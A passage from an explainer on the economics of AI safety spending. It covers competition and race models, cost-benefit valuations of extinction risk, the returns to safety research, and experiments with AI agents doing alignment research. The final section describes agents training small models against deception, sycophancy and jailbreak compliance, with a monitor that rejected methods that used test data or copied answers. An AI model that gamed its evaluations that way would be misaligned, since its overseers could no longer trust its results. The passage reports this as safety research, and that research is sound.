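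By the equal-slopes rule, a business buys safety data until the next piece saves only as much as it costs, which gives

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the price of a piece of data and A measures how much profit the business loses when its unit cost rises.

Suppose β = 1, bA = 400 and λ = 1, so each business wants N = 20. If ρ = 0.5 and the provider has 64 pieces of data, they count as 8, and each business adds 12 of its own. If the provider increases its data to 144 pieces, they count as 12, and each business cuts its own to 8, so the total is still 20. The provider's extra work makes products safer only once it exceeds what the businesses would have paid for anyway.

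Competition affects the result through A. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Each business counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when they move. With five businesses whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is about 2.3 times as large under the formulas as it would be if the businesses maximised their joint profit. With β = 1, each business then aims for about 53 percent more safety than the level that would maximise joint profit.

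In the same example, however, going from two competing businesses to five lowers each one's safety target by about 17 percent, because a business that sells less saves less from a lower unit cost. The target is about 3 percent below the level that would maximise profits and consumers' gains together. That level doesn't count the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it collects only part of what its safety work saves its customers. If it has half the bargaining power, ρ is still 0.5, and the businesses do some safety training themselves, a provider that charges a flat subscription on top of its running costs invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's joint profit. In the five-business example, a provider that charges per token (a small piece of text) invests about 18 percent of that amount. Anthropic's usage-based contracts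 look closer to the per-token case. The provider's incentive to invest grows with the number of customers, though, because its safety work helps all of them. With enough customers, it might do so much that the businesses need no safety training of their own.

Tsoy also compares ways for a government to increase safety:

| Policy | Effect on safety in Tsoy's model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the businesses' products | None if they already meet it; otherwise raises safety | Lowers profits; businesses may stop using AI if the standard is too strict |
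| Audit that holds the provider to a minimum | Businesses cut their own spending in response, so total safety rises only if the minimum is high | The provider may leave the market |
| Fines for accidents | Make accidents cost more; with β = 1, quadrupling the penalty doubles the businesses' target | Lower profits and may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | With β = 1, halving the businesses' price of data raises their target by about 41 percent | Cost public money |

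A subsidy to the provider's business customers raises total safety while they are still paying for some safety training. If the provider already does all of it, the government should subsidise the provider instead. An audit that leaves total safety unchanged can still be worthwhile, because the provider can do the work once for all its customers.

Making the provider pay part of the existing accident costs changes very little, because the provider raises its fees to match. New liability adds a reason to prevent accidents but also makes the whole business less profitable, so such liability improves safety mainly when training can prevent most of the accidents.

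These results come from equations rather than data on real companies, and they assume perfect enforcement. Changing the invented values would change the percentages above, but not the difference between beating a rival and benefiting the industry.

### When rivalry lowers safety

Models of a race to build the most advanced AI usually lead to the opposite conclusion. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. In its model, more teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill.

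An invented example shows why a team would do this. Two labs compete for a prize of 100. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, so each lab expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. A lab can move chips from safety to training, which raises its chance of winning to 60 percent but adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If only one lab does this, it expects 54.6. If both do, each again has a 50 percent chance of winning, the chance of disaster is 13 percent, and each expects 43.5. Both would have been better off leaving the chips in safety, but a lab that moved its chips back alone would expect only 36.4.

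Neither lab would make the move if it added more than about 16 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern when two companies can observe each other and change speed at any time. In their model, a disaster ends both companies' profits and becomes more likely the further the leading model gets ahead of safety. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

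In their model, faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a return on safety research that doesn't appear in a single company's accounts. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race, and hidden progress inside companies makes restraint harder.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that every company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total among more companies moves resources towards speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always speed up development in the model, but with few companies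 they can also make it safer, because each company has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) find that when competitors are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with resources than safety does. They also find that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse. The subsidised developer may use part of the money to go faster, and its rivals may respond by cutting their own safety work.

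Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. The model covers a dangerous period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. In the model, a larger safety budget reduces the risk far less than slowing down does. Raising every racing lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the chance only to about 54 percent.

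Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, so neither is a finding. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, the share assumed at the start. Competition's large role in the results therefore follows partly from that choice. The common rule isn't the best one for society, because it leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the labs' own.

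In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants could take unsafe actions that paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led participants to act less safely. The pressure to catch up can apparently reduce caution even when people bear the risk themselves. However, a laboratory game is a weak guide to how a company with lawyers and a board would behave.

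### Why the models disagree

The models give different results largely because they are built on different assumptions about who suffers from an accident and what a company gains by beating its rivals.

| | Tsoy's market | Race models |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from an accident | Mainly the business whose product failed | Every competitor, and possibly everyone else |
| What a company gains by beating rivals | Somewhat more sales | A large prize for arriving first, in most of the models |
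| What safety costs | Money for extra data, with no loss of usefulness | Speed, in most of the models |

Competition encourages care when customers can see an accident and blame the company responsible, because its rivals then gain from its carelessness. But if a disaster would hit every company equally, a company wins no customers by being more careful than a rival, and any time it spends on care helps the rival get ahead.

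Tsoy's assumption that safety doesn't reduce usefulness also matters, because a company short of chips can't always buy more safety without giving up speed. If the travel agencies had to launch late to make their chatbots safer, and the first to launch kept most of the customers, they might cut safety too.

Competition can also delay releases. Choi and colleagues find that when a company can learn about its own model's safety from a rival's release, it may wait and let the rival take the risk of going first. This is more likely when private testing is imprecise and the two models are similar. The companies might then release later than would be best for their joint profit, though a large enough advantage from being first can reverse this.

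Both kinds of model can describe the same developer. It might spend heavily to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because business customers notice, and too little on preventing a rare accident that would mostly hurt outsiders. A single figure for safety's share of the budget would combine the two, so a planner should ask who would bear the harm each safety project prevents. The company already has a commercial reason to pay for projects that protect its customers, but the private return on projects that protect outsiders will understate their value, and those projects are more likely to need money that doesn't depend on sales.

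## What a reduction in catastrophic risk is worth

A safety project that mostly protects outsiders earns the company little, so a planner has to value it some other way. Governments have the same problem with safer roads and cleaner air, and they use cost-benefit analysis, which puts a dollar value on the deaths a measure would prevent and compares it with the cost. Economists have applied this method to existential risk from AI (here, the risk of human extinction), and some recommend spending a large share of national income to reduce it.

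### The value of a statistical life

The method starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers either ask people directly or look at what they buy and which jobs they take. US agencies rely mainly on wages. Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year in pay for a job with a 1 in 10,000 lower annual risk of death. Together they give up $10 million a year, and on average one fewer of them dies each year. The $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It measures what many people together pay for small reductions in their risk, and one person facing certain death might pay far more or be able to pay far less.

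The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) uses a more cautious $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

In the short version of the calculation, which values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of US GDP per person, which Jones puts at around $85,000.

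This is the value of removing the whole risk. If spending removes only a fifth of it, the benefit falls to $20,000 a person, or $1,000 a year, about 1.2 percent of GDP. If it removes a hundredth, the benefit is $50 a year. Each figure is the most that people should be willing to pay for the reduction.

### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones needs to know how the risk falls as spending rises. In the model, a representative person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline, everyone dies with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

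u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, with c + x = y

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption now, V is the wellbeing from the rest of life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The risk depends on spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, which is 1 percent in the baseline. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of this risk, set at one half. The rate α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, and Jones sets it so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. In the baseline, that would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

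The best x is where the last dollar is worth the same in both uses:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

This is the equal-slopes rule again. The left side is what a dollar of consumption is worth, and the right side is what the next dollar of safety spending adds by making survival more likely. Putting the baseline values into Jones's equations gives the following, with each dollar valued at what it would be worth if nobody spent anything on safety:

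| Share of GDP spent each year | Remaining risk | Gain from the next dollar | Cost of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 4.23 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.85% | 2.99 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 0.75% | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| 15.8% | 0.67% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 0.63% | 1.06 | 1.56 |

The cost column rises because each dollar matters more to people who consume less. The two columns are equal at 15.8 percent, Jones's baseline result. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is halved, or to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

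Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input uniformly at random from a range. The ranges were 0 to 2 percent for the initial risk, 0 to 100 percent for the share of it that can be removed, 0 to 99 percent for the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the period.

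The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of them and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros came from cases where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose for the model's inputs, so they aren't the odds that a given budget is right.

Summaries of the paper often report these results imprecisely. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that optimal spending is at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but also mentions that it was zero in about a third of the scenarios. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), converts 1 to 8 percent of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, although 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion. The paper's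 own conclusion gives "more than 8%" as the answer for the baseline values, but that is the simulation average, and the baseline result is 15.8 percent. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes a much smaller sum, a third of 1 percent of GDP or about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify.

### The baseline costs more than it is worth

A more serious problem with the published shares is that the recommended programme costs four times what its benefit is worth at the paper's own prices. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

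The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. In the model, the value of a life is expressed in years of consumption, but spending is expressed as a share of ten years' income. The published 15.8 percent is correct only if a person's remaining life is worth 135 decades of consumption. The intended figure is 135 years, which is Jones's 180 years reduced because the risk arrives a decade from now. The benefit of safety spending is therefore too large by a factor equal to the number of years in the period, which is ten in the baseline. The slides use the same formulas.

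Measuring both sides in years changes most of the results:

| Case | Published share of GDP | Share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | About 5% |
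| Initial risk of 5% | Not reported | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 10% | Not reported | 15.8% |

By a rough estimate, more than three-quarters of the simulations would also give zero, compared with a third in the paper.

Large spending can still be justified, but only under stronger assumptions. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best share of GDP to spend is zero until the initial risk reaches about 2.4 percent, then rises quickly to 5 percent at a risk of 3.7 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, which is within the range AI researchers give in surveys, would still spend more than anyone spends now.

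The conclusion could also hold if the first dollars reduce risk more than the model assumes. In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 90,000, because the curve is set by what spending a whole year's GDP could achieve. Real safety budgets are far smaller, and the first few billion might pay for unusually good projects. The model doesn't allow for a few cheap, effective measures followed by many poor ones.

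### An ordinary government programme

Shulman and Thornley start from such a list. They price a ten-year package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters at less than $400 billion. They expect it to cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

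1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. A 0.1-point cut therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 lives saved in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
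4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, this falls to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even with cautious values at each step. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and the benefit to that group alone, about $517 billion, exceeds the package's cost. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they consider a better estimate, and they valued each life at $11.8 million and used a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

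Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the $400 billion package for AI safety and governance over the decade, while most of the rest goes to biological threats. At their most cautious values, $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Their calculation therefore supports far more than token spending on AI safety, but it doesn't justify spending $400 billion on it.

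Shulman and Thornley reach a more favourable answer than the corrected version of Jones's baseline, mainly because they expect each dollar to reduce risk by much more. On Jones's curve, spending $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, roughly a twentieth of the reduction they assume. Neither figure was measured. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining many worlds consistent with present evidence and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

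They also warn against adding up the risk reductions from separate projects as if each worked alone. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of then causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. One measure halves the first chance and another halves the second. Either would remove 0.5 percentage points by itself, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25. A company would make the same mistake if it asked five safety teams how much risk each could remove and added up the answers.

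### How far to trust the inputs

Jones begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown the 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison also omits the number of deaths the response prevented, which is needed to judge whether it was worth the cost. If a life is valued at $10 million, giving up 4 percent of GDP, or $3,400 a person, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points. People who stayed at home also had good reason to think they were protecting themselves, while taxpayers funding AI safety research have much less assurance of that.

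Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger. A worker who gives up $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to give up $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's model partly allows for this by treating each additional dollar given up as a greater sacrifice. The problem matters less for a single project than for a national programme. A project that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 changes each person's risk by less than a bicycle helmet might, and the usual valuation is suited to changes of that size.

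Extinction also differs from separate deaths because nobody survives. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people don't see these as equivalent. Counting extinction as worse would raise the value of preventing it.

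Official practice also varies. ABC News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency said it would still consider lives saved. On the same grounds, it would presumably object more strongly to putting a dollar value on AI risk.

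The probabilities of catastrophe rest on weaker evidence than the value of life does. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk, which is meant to be conservative compared with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, where the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley use estimates by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. For AI, Ord multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives 10 percent a century, or about 1 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley point out that researchers' answers in one earlier survey changed implausibly when the questions were slightly reworded.

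Available estimates of catastrophic risk over the coming decade or so range from about 1 to 10 percent. With matching units, Jones's recommended spending ranges from zero to 15.8 percent of GDP across those estimates. Because picking the most respectable survey can't settle the budget, a planner should check whether a project is still worth funding at the low end of the risk range.

The least supported input is the effect of money on risk. Jones chose the one half rather than estimating it, and the slides describe the short calculation as "incomplete" until someone knows how effective the spending is. The spending needn't all go to research. Jones suggests that slowing AI development or concentrating on narrower systems, such as those for medical research, might also be ways to reduce the risk. Both would reduce output, and safety budgets don't include that loss.

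### What delay costs

Slowing down AI delays some of its benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for them. In its simplest version, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 against $40,000), and this multiple rises as people get richer. Society should keep running the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 in this case.

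How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a risk aversion of 2 in Jones's notation, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, already below 6, so society shouldn't start.

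Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI. With a risk aversion of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption would raise this limit only to 7.1 percent. But if the AI also cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the limit would be 29 percent, because deaths prevented by medicine directly offset deaths risked in a catastrophe.

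This gives a way to estimate the harm from a delay. If a year's wait meant another year at the higher death rate, an extra 0.5 percent of the population would die, and growth would be lost too. Extra safety work during that year would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.5 percentage points to make up for these losses. But a planner should not attribute all of that harm to a six-week delay of one commercial model, because no single release is likely to halve the death rate.

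A forum post extending Jones's paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a six-month pause to the simple version of his model. AI brings 30 percent growth, and the pause lowers its annual extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause made people better off only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. The gains reached 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses were around 0.4 percent. The post also estimates the best length of pause, but a coding error affected those results, according to an August 2025 correction.

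### Counting future generations

All of Jones's main results in the 2025 paper count only people alive now. To include others, he adds the value of their lives to V. In one case, he adds one future generation as large as the present population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a typical adult today. This raises the average best share in the published simulations from 8.1 to 18.4 percent and reduces the proportion of simulations in which the best share is zero from 33.1 to 15.0 percent.

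Jones describes this as tripling the value of life, but exact tripling in his formula would give 27 percent in the baseline, not the published 29.5. The gap disappears if future lives are counted in full while present lives are shortened by the ten-year wait. With matching units, the answer is either about 5 percent of GDP or under 3 percent, depending on that choice.

Giving more weight to the future doesn't always favour caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a society with a risk aversion of 2 accepts at most a 7.1 percent risk for infinite consumption. If the society discounts the future very little, that limit falls to 3.1 percent, because it has more to lose. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 percent, since every later generation would live longer and the population would grow. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could wait twenty years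 and adopt a safer version, most of those generations would get the longer lives anyway, and accepting a 91 percent risk would make no sense. Jones says it may be best to delay until safety work stops lowering the risk.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by present citizens for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would reject it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much, since the best measures already pass that test and further ones would reduce risk less. Governments can also count whatever citizens are willing to pay to protect distant generations. At $5 a year for each American, that would be $1.65 billion a year for things such as refuges to help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild.

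### From a national budget to a company's

These results are fractions of GDP, so they don't establish what share of its budget a company should spend on safety. One percent of US GDP is almost eight times Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure at the latest rate. A country can also spend the money in universities, government testing bodies and biodefence. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax could raise national safety spending without changing how any developer divides its compute.

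A company also controls only part of the risk. If five developers each caused a fifth of it, one that made its own models perfectly safe would directly remove at most a fifth. It could reduce the risk further by publishing a method that its rivals adopted, but the reduction might be smaller if rivals used its caution to get ahead. Gilson quotes Jones calling the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma, which is similar to the two-lab race described earlier.

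A company can use the national calculation to put a price on reducing risk. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth about $3.3 billion to 330 million Americans. A safety project that costs $100 million therefore benefits the country if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 33 million. On Jones's baseline curve, $100 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 90 million, which is too little to justify the project. If the project is as effective as Shulman and Thornley assume their whole package to be, the reduction is well above the threshold.

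At the same price, the six-week delay that cost a developer $0.66 billion in profit would need to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 5 million to cover that loss, and by more if customers' losses are included. The company would receive little of that benefit.

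## How much safety an extra dollar buys

Given a price on risk, a planner can work out how much a safety project must achieve to be worth funding. To predict how much it will achieve, the planner also needs a returns curve, which relates spending on safety to results. Modelers usually assume diminishing returns, which is probably right for large budgets, but the best budget also depends on how fast the returns fall.

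### What a tenfold rise buys

On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold rise in spending adds the same amount to the result. On a power-law curve, the result is proportional to spending raised to an exponent below 1 (0.5 for the square roots in the opening example). On a threshold curve, spending achieves little until it nears a critical level, and then it achieves a lot.

The last column of the table applies if the next safety dollar is now worth $5 and the organisation keeps adding money until the next dollar is worth $1.

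| Curve | Total result after a tenfold rise | Value of the next dollar after the rise | Best budget if the next dollar is now worth $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Up by as much as the last tenfold rise added | A tenth of what it was | 5 times the present one |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 2.0 times | A fifth | 10 times |
| Square root | 3.2 times | About a third | 25 times |
| Threshold | Anywhere from no change to success | May rise before it falls | Depends on how far away the threshold is |

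Two planners who agree about today's returns could therefore want budgets that differ fivefold.

The exponent of 0.3 comes from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), which models how fast philanthropic funders should spend. At that exponent, doubling a year's research spending produces 23 percent more progress that year. The paper's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so a tenfold rise in spending could multiply the year's progress by between 1.3 and 4. Both the estimate and the interval are guesses by Cook, who reports spending as little as five minutes on some inputs.

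Their model also contains a threshold. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of how prepared the funders are when it arrives, and preparedness comes from research and from influence over developers. The model's score is roughly that chance, discounted for delay and other risks. It is 0.04 if funders start with $40 million, 0.09 with $400 million, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.67 with $40 billion. Each tenfold rise adds more to the score than the one before, but the gain for each extra billion dollars falls from about 0.13 to 0.06 and then to 0.01. Returns per dollar can therefore diminish even on the steep part of an S-curve.

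### The case for a logarithmic curve

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that returns will be roughly logarithmic in any area with many different one-off problems. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost 1 unit each to solve, ten that cost 10 and ten that cost 100, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, each group of ten costs ten times as much as the one before but adds the same value.

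The argument holds only if the difficulty of problems is spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and has little to do with their value, and if no single discovery outweighs the rest. That last condition may fail for AI safety. If one method of controlling very capable systems mattered more than everything else in the field, progress would come in a jump, and a smooth curve would predict it poorly.

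Researchers don't always know which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they work on every problem at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, the return on the next unit falls by a factor of about 1.4 when total spending rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that a logarithmic curve would give.

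There is some evidence from other fields. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in young ones. AI safety is young, so its returns may fall more slowly than the logarithmic law implies, although a count of contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

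If returns are logarithmic, a safety budget that grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does, adds the same amount of progress every year. The shape of the curve also affects how much a disagreement about the weight on safety changes the best budget split. In the opening example, doubling the safety coefficient raised the best safety share from 10 to 31 percent. If both curves were logarithmic and the best share again started at 10 percent, doubling the weight on safety would raise it to only 18 percent.

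### Why returns fall, and why they may rise first

As a programme grows, it uses up its best projects. It also runs short of experienced researchers and has to give work to people who need more supervision. Teams repeat each other's work too. If teams choose independently among 20 equally good projects, ten teams cover about 8 projects and twenty teams cover about 13.

Coordination can reduce duplicated work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. When they all had the same starting point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than when each got a different, deliberately vague one.

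Small budgets can have rising returns because some costs come before any results. Suppose a safety study costs $300,000, or $100,000 once the organisation has built a $2 million testing platform. A $3 million budget pays for 10 studies with or without the platform. A $6 million budget pays for 20 without it and 40 with it, so doubling the budget can quadruple the number of studies. Access to large models can be a similar upfront cost, and so can hiring the minimum team needed to keep an experiment running when somebody leaves. A planner who sees weak results from a very small team should therefore check whether it is below that minimum before concluding that the work has poor returns.

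### Safety taxes

The amount of safety work needed can also change as models improve. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this with a "safety tax", the total investment in safety needed to avert a danger divided by the total investment in capability. A tax of 10 percent means $10 of safety work for every $100 of capability work, so safety makes up about 9 percent of the combined spending.

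Some problems only need to be solved once. After engineers learned to build with fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings, so the required investment levelled off. Computer security is an ongoing problem because each change in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. Most problems are a mix of the two, and a solution may remove most of the problem but still cost a little each time it is used.

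Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax to start low, while a technology is too weak to do much harm, then rise to a peak and fall to a long-run level. The peak includes the cost of working out how to make the technology safe, which later users don't have to pay again. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether competitors can coordinate to pay the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives.

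A sudden rise in the required tax is hard to meet because the tax applies to past capability investment as well as new. Suppose a developer has invested 100 units in capability and 5 in safety. Its next model needs another 10 units of capability work, and the required tax at that level is 20 percent of total capability investment. Total safety investment then has to reach 22 units, so the developer must add 17 units to safety alongside the 10 for capability. Safety therefore takes 63 percent of its new spending.

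Safety comes in degrees, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve for each level of risk. If engineers understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, and a little more spending greatly reduces the risk. For AI, where nobody knows how hard the problem is, the curves may lie far apart. Spending ten times as much might then move an organisation down one level of risk without making it safe.

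### Money, people, compute and access

An extra dollar buys little safety if the organisation is short of something other than money. Suppose a safety project needs one researcher and $200,000 of compute. A team with ten researchers and $1 million of compute can run five projects. Another $200,000 of compute would allow a sixth, but another researcher would not. With $3 million of compute, the team could run ten projects and would need another researcher, not more compute, to run an eleventh.

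At a leading company such as Anthropic, compute is usually the scarce input, so giving the safety team more money does little unless the team also gets chip-hours.

For research on frontier models, universities seem to lack access to the models more than anything else. In the April 2026 experiment, Anthropic's agents found a method that worked very well on small open-weight models. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement wasn't statistically significant, though the company tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. A university team with the same idea probably couldn't have run that test at any price, because it would have needed Anthropic's model and training system.

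For work on small open models, people may matter more than compute. The research centre CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, and more of them named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued. However, the survey predates today's AI agents and covered AI research in general.

Non-profits lack people who can supervise others. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, at least five times the 373 safety staff Glass.ai found at four leading companies. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. But another post, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, describes organisations that can't absorb these recruits even when they have funding, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well. So they hire people who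 already need little supervision, which doesn't increase the supply of such people.

A donation to such an organisation may do more good if it pays for a senior researcher's time or a good manager rather than another junior hire. Both posts are based on their writers' knowledge of the field rather than a systematic count, so a funder should ask each applicant what it would do with 50 percent more money and who would supervise the work.

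### AI agents as safety researchers

If AI agents can do safety research, a shortage of people might matter less. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks).

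For each failure, the agents worked like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
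5. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could read the scores and code before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the score measured what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. If a model began at 0.6 out of 1 and reached 0.8, the method closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five tests, so it was zero if even one test showed no improvement.

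Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than the untrained model in almost all simulated conversations that tested for the same behaviour.

The agents' methods reduced the ability to follow instructions in all ten cases, though, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with their sample sizes the check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points.

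### The comparison with 28 people

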